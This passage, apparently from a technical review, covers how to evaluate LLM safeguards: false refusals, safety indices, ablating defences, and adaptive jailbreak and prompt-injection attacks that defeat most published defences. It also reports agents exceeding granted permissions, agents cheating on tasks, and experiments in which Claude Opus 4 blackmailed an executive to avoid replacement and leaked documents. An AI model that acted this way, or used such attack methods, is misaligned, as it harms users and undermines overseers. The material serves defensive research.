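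False alarms also build up when a test counts an attack as successful if any one of many responses passes. If f is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. Phrase matching found at least one success for every request, and the StrongREJECT criteria found at least one for half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

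### False refusals

A system that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, so every test also needs to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks.

Choosing the harmless requests is difficult because few systems refuse obviously harmless ones, such as a request for a recipe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, with similar requests that are unsafe. The pairs catch models that refuse because of alarming words as well as models that answer everything. The page now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models well.

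The choice of harmless test requests can greatly change the measured rate of false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors so that it blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. On harmless requests that mirrored harmful ones, the same detector raised refusals from 8% to 26%. The model refused 8% with no safeguard, so testers should attribute only the 18-point increase to the detector. The system prompt that urged refusal raised false refusals more, from 8% to 39% on the mirrored requests and from 16% to 86% on another set of harmless ones. It didn't help against the strongest attack, which succeeded 75% of the time with the prompt and 74% against the bare model. It did help against the older attack string, so whether the prompt is worth the extra refusals depends on which attacks are used.

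Whether a classifier is worth using depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one. A developer might accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably shouldn't accept it to prevent rude limericks.

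### Putting both outcomes in one score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index uses four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

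If an index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, a model that refuses everything no longer gets a perfect score, but it still gets some credit. In a simple weighted average with 60% of the weight on refusals, that model scores 60. So does a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones. A buyer who sees only the index can't tell the first model, which is useless, from the second, which is dangerous, so the two rates need to appear beside it.

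The index also counts refusals, so a useless answer to a harmful request lowers a model's score as much as a detailed one. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Refusals in these areas are especially hard to score as right or wrong. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open ones locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but a gap between an open and a proprietary model may come from the software around the models rather than their training.

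Harmful actions by AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks for a user, are mostly left for later versions and may need a different kind of score.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Suppose a user asks an agent to share one file with a colleague. The agent makes the whole folder public, and the colleague opens the file. The request was harmless and the agent complied, so a test that checks only for refusal or compliance counts this as a success.

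Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that such tests are bound to miss this. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a grader can find the harm by reading the answer. The harm in an action often lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. If a is the action and A the authority granted, the agent has shown restraint when

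auth(a) ⊆ A,

that is, when everything the action has the power to do falls within what the user allowed. The usual score depends only on whether the agent refused and whether the request was labelled harmful. Sharing the file and exposing the folder are the same on both counts, so they must get the same score. Li and Zhao would report three results separately: competence (the agent did the task), restraint, and resistance (it didn't obey an attacker).

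This criticism is correct for tests that label requests, and it follows from the definitions alone, but a test can label actions instead. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated users who interact with an agent over an average of about 15 turns. They judge each run by the tools the agent used and the permissions in force at the time, so an action that was allowed early on can become a violation once an approval expires. A run can end in safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or no clear result. These labels separate acting from refusing and still identify an agent that exceeds its permissions.

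Checking an agent's actions against written permissions doesn't catch everything Li and Zhao have in mind. If the permissions let the agent change both files and folders, exposing a folder may count as safe. This may be part of why estimates of the problem differ so much. Li and Zhao cite a study in which agents kept to the least authority the task required in under 15% of requests, even with no attacker involved. In *BLINDSPOT*, which checks only whether the agent broke a rule, the rate of unsafe completion ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

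The results also bear on whether safety and usefulness trade off. Li and Zhao call the trade-off an artefact of scoring both on a single scale. Among the 13 models that Asif and colleagues tested, those with more unsafe completions also tended to over-refuse more, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Mistral Large 3 was worst on both measures and GPT-5.6 Sol was best on both. Differences in general capability could explain much of this pattern, and it has exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had only 4% unsafe completions but 17% over-refusals. Still, models that refuse more evidently do not always do less harm.

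Li and Zhao go further and claim that training cannot make agents stay within their authority, because the text the model receives doesn't contain the information it would need. They want software outside the model to check each action against the user's permissions. In their most striking evidence, a model trained to reject prompt injections carried out planted requests to delete accounts in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. This shows that one kind of training can backfire, but not that all training must. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2% is hard to reconcile with their claim, especially as the model also completed 94% of legitimate tasks. Developers can put permissions into the text a model receives, and some models seem to follow them fairly well.

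Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, already reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks separately from how often attackers get past the safeguards against misuse. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success, and the agent cheated in 8.0% of runs on tasks that gave it no reason to refuse.

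## Removing safeguards one at a time

An ablation removes or disables one component of a system and keeps the rest the same, to see what that component contributed. Researchers also ablate parts of neural networks, but here the components are whole safeguards. Suppose a developer runs a system prompt, a detector and two classifiers. Switching all four on and off together shows only their combined effect. The developer needs an ablation to find out whether one classifier provides nearly all the protection while the other safeguards mostly turn away harmless users.

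A full ablation has four kinds of run: the complete system, the bare model with every safeguard off, the bare model with one safeguard added at a time, and the complete system with one safeguard removed at a time. With n safeguards, that makes 2n + 2 configurations, so a system with seven needs 16, compared with 128 for testing every combination. The tester uses the same harmful and harmless requests, grader and attack effort for every configuration, and keeps the result for each request because comparing configurations request by request is more precise than comparing totals.

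Each configuration also needs several runs. In the study of seven safeguards discussed above, Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts through the same configurations, and 6.3% of the responses changed even though the model was set to pick the most likely next word at every step. Automated attacks vary far more from run to run. On one of the study's two models, the first two runs seemed to confirm a result from the other model, but the evidence for it disappeared with the third run.

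### Alone and left out

Removing a safeguard from a complete system shows how much protection the system loses without it, which can differ greatly from how much that safeguard would protect a model with no others. Suppose a developer runs two identical filters. Each works well alone, but removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks the same prompts. A tester who only removed safeguards one at a time would conclude that both filters were useless, and a developer who then removed both would lose all the protection they provide.

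*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests both arrangements on four guard models that check a model's answers. It measures how much each set of guards cut the success of five attacks, averaged over the attacks and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. All four guards together cut it by 87.6%.

| Guard model | Cut when used alone | Cut by the other three | Lost by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
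| WildGuard | 70.8% | 79.0% | 8.6 points |
| GuardReasoner | 67.2% | 84.6% | 3.0 points |
| LlamaGuard | 67.0% | 83.2% | 4.4 points |
| XGuard | 15.8% | 86.7% | 0.9 points |

Neither column of contributions adds up to 87.6, and neither needs to. The figures for each guard alone are the relevant ones for a developer deciding whether to add a first guard. For a developer who already runs all four and wants to reduce computation, the relevant figures are in the last column, where XGuard is the obvious candidate to drop.

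The order of the safeguards can matter. Luo and Han also tested safeguards that rewrite or add to the user's prompt. Two of these cut attack success by 21.9% in one order and by 30.5% in the other. A tester therefore has to fix the order when defining the complete system.

How much each safeguard contributes also depends on the attack. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight safeguards separately and all together on nine models. One attack, which starts from known jailbreak templates, succeeded 87% of the time with no added safeguard. Prompt-Guard, a small detector, reduced that to zero on its own, so the other seven could not reduce it further. Against another attack, which writes more varied and natural prompts, Prompt-Guard only reduced success from 65% to 59%. The best single safeguard reduced it to 35% and all eight together reduced it to 19%, so combining safeguards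 helped against this attack. A third attack still succeeded 36% of the time against all eight.

### Seven safeguards under two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed went further and let the attacker adapt to each safeguard. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They tested each configuration with 100 harmful requests in each of three independent runs, for a total of 300 attempts per configuration.

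Two of their seven safeguards are filters for statistically odd text, and two are probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations at an early or a middle layer. The others are a guard model, a system prompt encouraging the model to refuse, and a "perturbation aggregator". The aggregator makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then returns either a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is more common. This is meant to defeat carefully tuned jailbreaks, which should stop working when their characters change.

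The first attack was an automated search that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The second used another language model to write the prompts and tried only 24.

| Safeguard in use | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-urging system prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
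| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Under the first attack, five safeguards left the success rate statistically unchanged, with each result inside the 95% confidence interval for the model without safeguards (69% to 79%). The aggregator lowered it a little and the guard model lowered it a great deal, so a tester who ran only this attack would keep the guard model and might drop everything else.

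The second attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, over six times as often as the first, on a much smaller budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the wording of the prompts, saying the guard flagged the first attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many of the second's as harmless. Without the guard, the second attack succeeded 22% of the time, which is within the confidence interval for its success rate with the guard (15% to 24%). The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the guard prevented anything against this attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard isn't useless because 81% of attempts still failed, but 78% also failed on the bare model.

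The system prompt did nothing against the first attack but was the most effective of the seven safeguards against the second. If someone chose among these safeguards based on a single attack, their choice would depend partly on which attack they happened to test.

### Testing a small difference

The aggregator's drop from 74% to 65% could be luck, because its confidence interval (59% to 70%) just overlaps the bare model's. Pairing the attempts gives a better test. For each request in each run, the tester records whether the attack succeeded with and without the aggregator. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose results differ, since the others contain no information about which configuration is safer.

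There were 58 of these. In 43, the attack succeeded only without the aggregator, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. The difference, 28 out of 300, is the 9-point drop. If the aggregator made no difference, each of the 58 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(58, 0) + C(58, 1) + … + C(58, 15)] / 2⁵⁸ ≈ 0.0003,

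where C(58, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 58, and the factor of 2 allows for a split in either direction. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. The test does treat the 300 pairs as independent, although they come from only 100 requests, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

The comparison pairs results by request, but the prompts could differ between configurations because the attacker searched for new ones against each safeguard. This is the right way to estimate the effect once attackers respond. Replaying fixed prompts gives a different figure. In one run, prompts found against the bare model succeeded 76% of the time on that model and 54% of the time against the aggregator, a 22-point effect, compared with 9 points when the attacker could adapt.

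Separate searches can also mislead. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the study's other target, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the bare model and 50% of the time against the aggregator. Most of that increase came from better prompts. Each search against a safeguard started with the prompts already found against the bare model and improved on them, so the bare model had faced a weaker attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts found against the aggregator to the bare model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% through the aggregator, a gap that chance could explain. A tester can catch this problem by also sending the prompts from every search to the bare model.

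### How two safeguards combine

Developers combine safeguards hoping that one will catch what another misses. This happens less often when the safeguards tend to fail on the same prompts.

Let b1 be 1 if a harmful prompt gets past the first safeguard and 0 if it doesn't, and define b2 in the same way for the second. Their averages, p1 and p2, are the two failure rates. A prompt gets past both exactly when b1b2 = 1, so the failure rate of the pair is E[b1b2], where E is the average over prompts. The covariance of b1 and b2 is E[b1b2] − p1p2. Their correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

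Pr(past both) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

Suppose each safeguard lets through 20% of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If they fail independently, ρ is 0 and the pair lets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If ρ is 0.6, the correlation adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6 percentage points, so the pair lets through 13.6%. A developer who assumed independence would expect the second safeguard to stop 80% of the attacks that got past the first, but it stops about a third. The second safeguard still helps, and would be useless only if it let through every attack that the first does.

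The four guard models in the table above are far from independent. If they were independent, we could multiply the shares that each lets through alone, and the four together would let through about 2.7% of the attacks that had succeeded. They actually let through 12.4%. This comparison is rough because those shares are averages over several attacks.

### Three quantities that look alike

The correlation in the formula applies to safeguards that receive the same prompts, but an adaptive attacker sends different prompts to each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three quantities that a tester could easily confuse.

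*Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the tendency of the same harmful requests to succeed against both safeguards when the attacker writes new prompts for each safeguard. *Prompt-level co-failure* is the tendency of both safeguards to miss the same prompt, which ρ measures in the formula. The *assembled-stack residual* is an attacker's success rate against the whole system, which is what a developer most needs to know. For example, two safeguards could both be weak against requests for malware, yet each could catch the prompts that get past the other. An attacker would then need a single prompt that gets past both, which might be hard to find or might not exist.

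The study has an unusually good control for co-vulnerability, the tendency of safeguards to fail on the same requests. The researchers ran the first attack three times on the model without safeguards and correlated the lists of requests on which it succeeded. The three correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 and averaged 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was between the two probes, which could share a blind spot because they read the same network and learned from the same examples, but it was barely above the control's average and within its range. The safeguards don't fail independently, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to how any particular pair works.

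The bare model was just as useful a control for measuring whether safeguards fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked a single prompt. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the bare model. Without that comparison, the two would have looked like the worst possible pairing.

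Blocking a lot of prompts didn't guarantee protection either. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's, so nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but gave more protection. Its results had a correlation of 0.52 with the bare model's, so many of the prompts it blocked would have succeeded.

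### Attacking the assembled stack

Separate tests of the six safeguards other than the guard model overestimated how well they would work together. All six failed on the same 47% of requests in those tests, so the stack was predicted to fail at that rate. When the attacker took on all six together, 57% of attempts succeeded. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so the stack improved on it by about 7 points rather than the predicted 17. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

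Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gap down to safeguards interacting. Some of it, though, probably comes from the prediction itself. An automated attack misses some requests by bad luck, and the prediction counts a request as safe if any one of the separate attacks missed it. Take two runs against the bare model, each succeeding on 74% of requests, with the correlation of 0.62 from the control. By the stacking formula, both succeed on

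0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests. The method would therefore predict a 7-point reduction from two safeguards that don't exist. The practical advice is the same either way: a developer has to attack the stack it intends to use.

All seven safeguards together, including the guard model, let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference well within chance. Removing the guard from the full stack raised the rate from 2% to 57%. By both comparisons, the guard provided nearly all the protection against this attack. The researchers did not try removing any other safeguard from the full stack, so their results can't show which of the remaining six a developer could most safely remove.

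False refusals added up faster than protection did. Of the study's 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, so a developer would expect the stack to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. These requests involved no attack, and the result was identical in all three runs, so this is stronger evidence that the safeguards interact than the gap in attack success is. They probably interact because two of them change how the model answers instead of just blocking. The model might answer a harmless question under a system prompt that urges caution, and might also answer a version with scrambled characters, but refuse when the two are combined. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

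A developer worried only about the first attack can use one guard model, which lets through 3% of those attacks and refuses 26% of harmless requests, or seven safeguards, which let through 2% and refuse 83%. Almost all such developers should choose the single guard model. The second attack makes the decision harder because the system prompt protected best against it but also caused more false refusals than any other single safeguard.

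### System prompts

A system prompt rarely contains only safety instructions. It may also set the model's role, describe its tools or give it a goal, so removing the whole prompt changes all of these at once. This weakens comparisons between a consumer product with its normal prompt and the bare model, such as the Fable 5.1 figures given earlier. Anthropic reports the same kind of improvement for Claude Opus 5 and attributes it to the prompt's safety instructions. That explanation is plausible, but a cleaner test would remove only those instructions.

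Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments, published in 2025, changed only the safety instructions. The researchers put models in charge of e-mail at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests. The model then learned from the company's e-mails that management was taking the company in a different direction and would replace the model that day, and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 trials. In a second scenario, it leaked confidential documents to a competitor equally often.

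The researchers then added three rules to the system prompt: don't endanger people, don't spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, and don't disclose confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%. With 100 trials per figure, chance can't explain either drop. The rules helped, but not enough to rely on, even though they named the acts the model went on to commit. Because the researchers added all three at once, the results don't show whether a single rule caused most of the reduction.

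In a control condition with neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. The 37% figure is therefore not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The researchers had also revised the scenarios repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely, and had left the model no harmless way to reach its goal.

They also ran a version with the threat of replacement but no assigned goal and no conflict over the company's direction. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 86%, a smaller drop than the three rules produced, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to zero. The result of a system prompt ablation therefore applies only to the model tested, and developers need to repeat the ablation after an upgrade. In later work, Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment rates to zero by training on a small set of chats in which the model advises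 users about ethical dilemmas. The three rules would have no measurable effect on a model that never blackmails anyone in the test.

In jailbreak tests, individual safeguards mostly have modest effects. Chu and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the prompt reduced attack success by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the attack. Luo and Han tested four prompt-based safeguards one at a time and found relative reductions of 2% to 18%. One that reduced attack success by just 2.2% also lowered the models' score on ordinary tasks by 16.3%. These safeguards are easy to install, which may be why developers don't always check how they affect the model's performance in use.

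### What small, old models can't show

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are far less capable than the models people now use, and neither is a good guide to how often safeguards fail on a current system. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak main target on purpose, because a tester can't compare safeguards that never fail. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the first attack succeeded on only 15% of attempts with no safeguard and on none of 300 against all seven. Estimates of the no-defence correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to serve as a control. The seven safeguards together also refused every harmless request, but the model had already refused half of them with no safeguard. Against a strong production classifier, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, these automated attacks would probably succeed too rarely to analyse.

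Luo and Han also found in pilot tests that their attacks almost never succeeded on the best proprietary models, so they developed their combinations of safeguards on older models and checked them on two newer small ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The largest combination cut attack success by 100% on the first and 96.3% on the second, while false refusals on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose from zero to about 8% on both. This is some evidence that the combinations also work on newer models. But Luo and Han chose the attacks because they worked on models without added safeguards, and did not adapt them to the combinations.

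Published tests of frontier models tend to switch all the safeguards on or off together. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that prompt injections against the model as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For the earlier Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These results directly measure the safeguards' combined effect on models people actually use, but they don't show which safeguard made the difference. Outsiders usually can't find out, because they can't switch off a developer's internal safeguards. Luo and Han suggest that developers could give them that control through their red-teaming programmes.

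## Testing against attackers who know the safeguard

The guard model in the last section stopped nearly all attempts that used one attack and few, if any, that used another. So a tester who wants to know how well a safeguard will work in use has to run an adaptive test, which searches for the attacks most likely to beat it.

### Building the test

The tester should know how the safeguard works before attacking it. Security engineers have assumed this of attackers since the nineteenth century, because a design that relies on secrecy stops being safe once somebody leaks it or works it out. When Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write attacks, they gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. Such knowledge helped against MELON, a defence that runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. An automated search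 succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with its paper and code.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker sees after each attempt. The attacker may see only whether the system blocked the message, or it may also see the full reply or a detector's confidence score. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this feedback helps. In their benchmark, one language model attacks another that is doing a task such as auditing vendors or answering support tickets, and a program checks whether the target broke a stated rule. On three of the scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no record of the earlier ones won none.

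In an automated attack, a program proposes a batch of inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. Scoring is the hard part. A yes-or-no score can't guide the search while every attempt fails, so testers usually give partial credit. The search may then find inputs that raise the score without doing any harm. Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem with one defence, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

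People can also work this way, with more imagination and fewer attempts, but they cost more and vary in skill. For the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each to get harmful answers from four defended models. The testers succeeded on 52% to 88% of requests, depending on the model. The researchers also attacked three of the models with six automated programs, which together succeeded on 8% to 68% of requests. Part of the gap arose because people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. In the developers' own tests of the fourth model, automated attacks had a success rate of zero, but the human testers succeeded 70% of the time.

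No test can cover every input, so the tester should set a budget in advance and plot successes against effort. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was after 15 rounds in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the result is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may mean only that one method has reached its limit. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted attempts, yet it missed some scenarios that people could break, so it is worth trying a different attacker before stopping. In the benchmark, three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they had three times as many contests.

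Finally, the comparison with the bare model is only fair if the tester attacks that model just as hard.

### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, each with the methods they expected to work best. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers tested seven of the defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a benchmark that measures whether planted instructions divert an agent from its user's task.

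| Defence | Family | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
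| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A third prompt-based defence, RPO, adds an automatically optimized prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Attacks on RPO succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method.

Training-based defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore planted instructions, and its developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% on the ordinary Llama model, so the training lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points. Attacks also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defence against planted instructions, failed in every case tested.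 Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where adversarial training gave real protection only if developers searched for new worst-case pictures throughout training instead of preparing a fixed set beforehand.

The filters are detectors that developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, though Google hasn't published how Model Armor works. The last family, which includes MELON and Data Sentinel, relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to ignore the input and repeat a secret phrase, and treats the input as an attack if the detector doesn't repeat it. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case and made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

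PIGuard was the main exception. Attacks succeeded against it 71% of the time, 29 points below the rate for the bare model, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Overblocking can't fully explain the lower attack rate, because Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and still let through 90% of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still protect the agent if someone adjusted it to block an acceptable number of harmless inputs.

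The row for the bare model is the most useful one in the table. Static attacks succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% of the time with Spotlighting, so a tester who included the bare model would have seen, even with a static test, that Spotlighting did almost nothing on this model. On GPT-5 Mini, the same static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only on that model could have reported a perfect result for any defence.

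The GPT-5 Mini results also complicate Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defences added no robustness. The figures for the other three models support that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, this gap is too large to be sampling error alone. But the search varies a lot between runs, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before crediting Spotlighting with the 28-point drop.

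### What a crowd adds

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote inputs for an agent and watched its actions in real time. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they beat every challenge.

People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, the static attack on none, and people collectively on 100%. The collective figure counts a scenario as a success if any one person succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer whose product is open to the public should probably use the collective figure, but it would be far too high for a claim about a single attacker of ordinary skill.

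### The gap in newer models

Static and adaptive tests still give different results in 2026. Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests on 21 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both attacker and target. On the first attempt, attackers' success rates were 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After up to 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Their earlier abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%. Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, since attackers with 15 attempts but no record of the earlier ones never won in the comparison described above.

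Another experiment helps explain why collections of old attacks are weak tests. The researchers replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model the attacker had beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two. A static collection consists largely of attacks that people found against other systems, so most of them would fail against a new system even if it had no safeguard.

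Some safeguards do reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to prefer its original task description when later material contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the success rate of attacks by Opus fell from 41% to 26%, but this overall figure hides how much the effect varied between scenarios. In the two scenarios that relied on fake authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario where the attacker tries to extract a password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph.

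*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on a set of 7,826 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five models, each from a different company, judged it harmful. Static disguises, such as ciphers and fixed role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive search that explored a branching set of prompts succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

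These rates aren't directly comparable, because a static attempt is one disguised message and an adaptive attempt is a whole search. But that difference can't explain the gap. Even if each of the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 had involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of the requests.

More than half of the successful searches against Fable 5 succeeded at the first step, so the search did not need much persistence. An even simpler attack, rephrasing a request once in a persuasive way with no feedback, worked on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. Still, a developer can't assume that a safeguard's test result on one version will hold for the next.

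Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1% respectively. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack came mostly from declining to answer. An empty reply still gives an attacker nothing, but the value of this advantage depends on how many harmless requests Fable 5 also declines, which the study did not measure. The study also did not cover the system prompts, filters and monitoring of finished products, which would probably lower the success rates.

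Developers still publicize results against known attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. Testing against a known technique is a good way to check that a repair works, but it can't show how the classifier will do against a new technique designed to get around it.

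### Classifiers that held out longer

The strongest evidence that a safeguard can withstand informed attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes two classifiers that guard a model, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

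Anthropic told outside testers how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One method seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Testing the classifier on its own would not have revealed this error.

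The researchers then sent a random sample of the testers' prompts to versions of the model with more and more protection.

| Protection | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the classifiers prevented far more harm than refusal training did. But the testers had written the prompts to get past the full system, and the researchers think this rewording often changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave little useful information. Someone using the helpful-only model would have asked directly and succeeded much more than 16% of the time. The table therefore understates how much the safeguards together reduce harm. The 0.5% is a rate per prompt, not the chance that a persistent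 attacker eventually succeeds.

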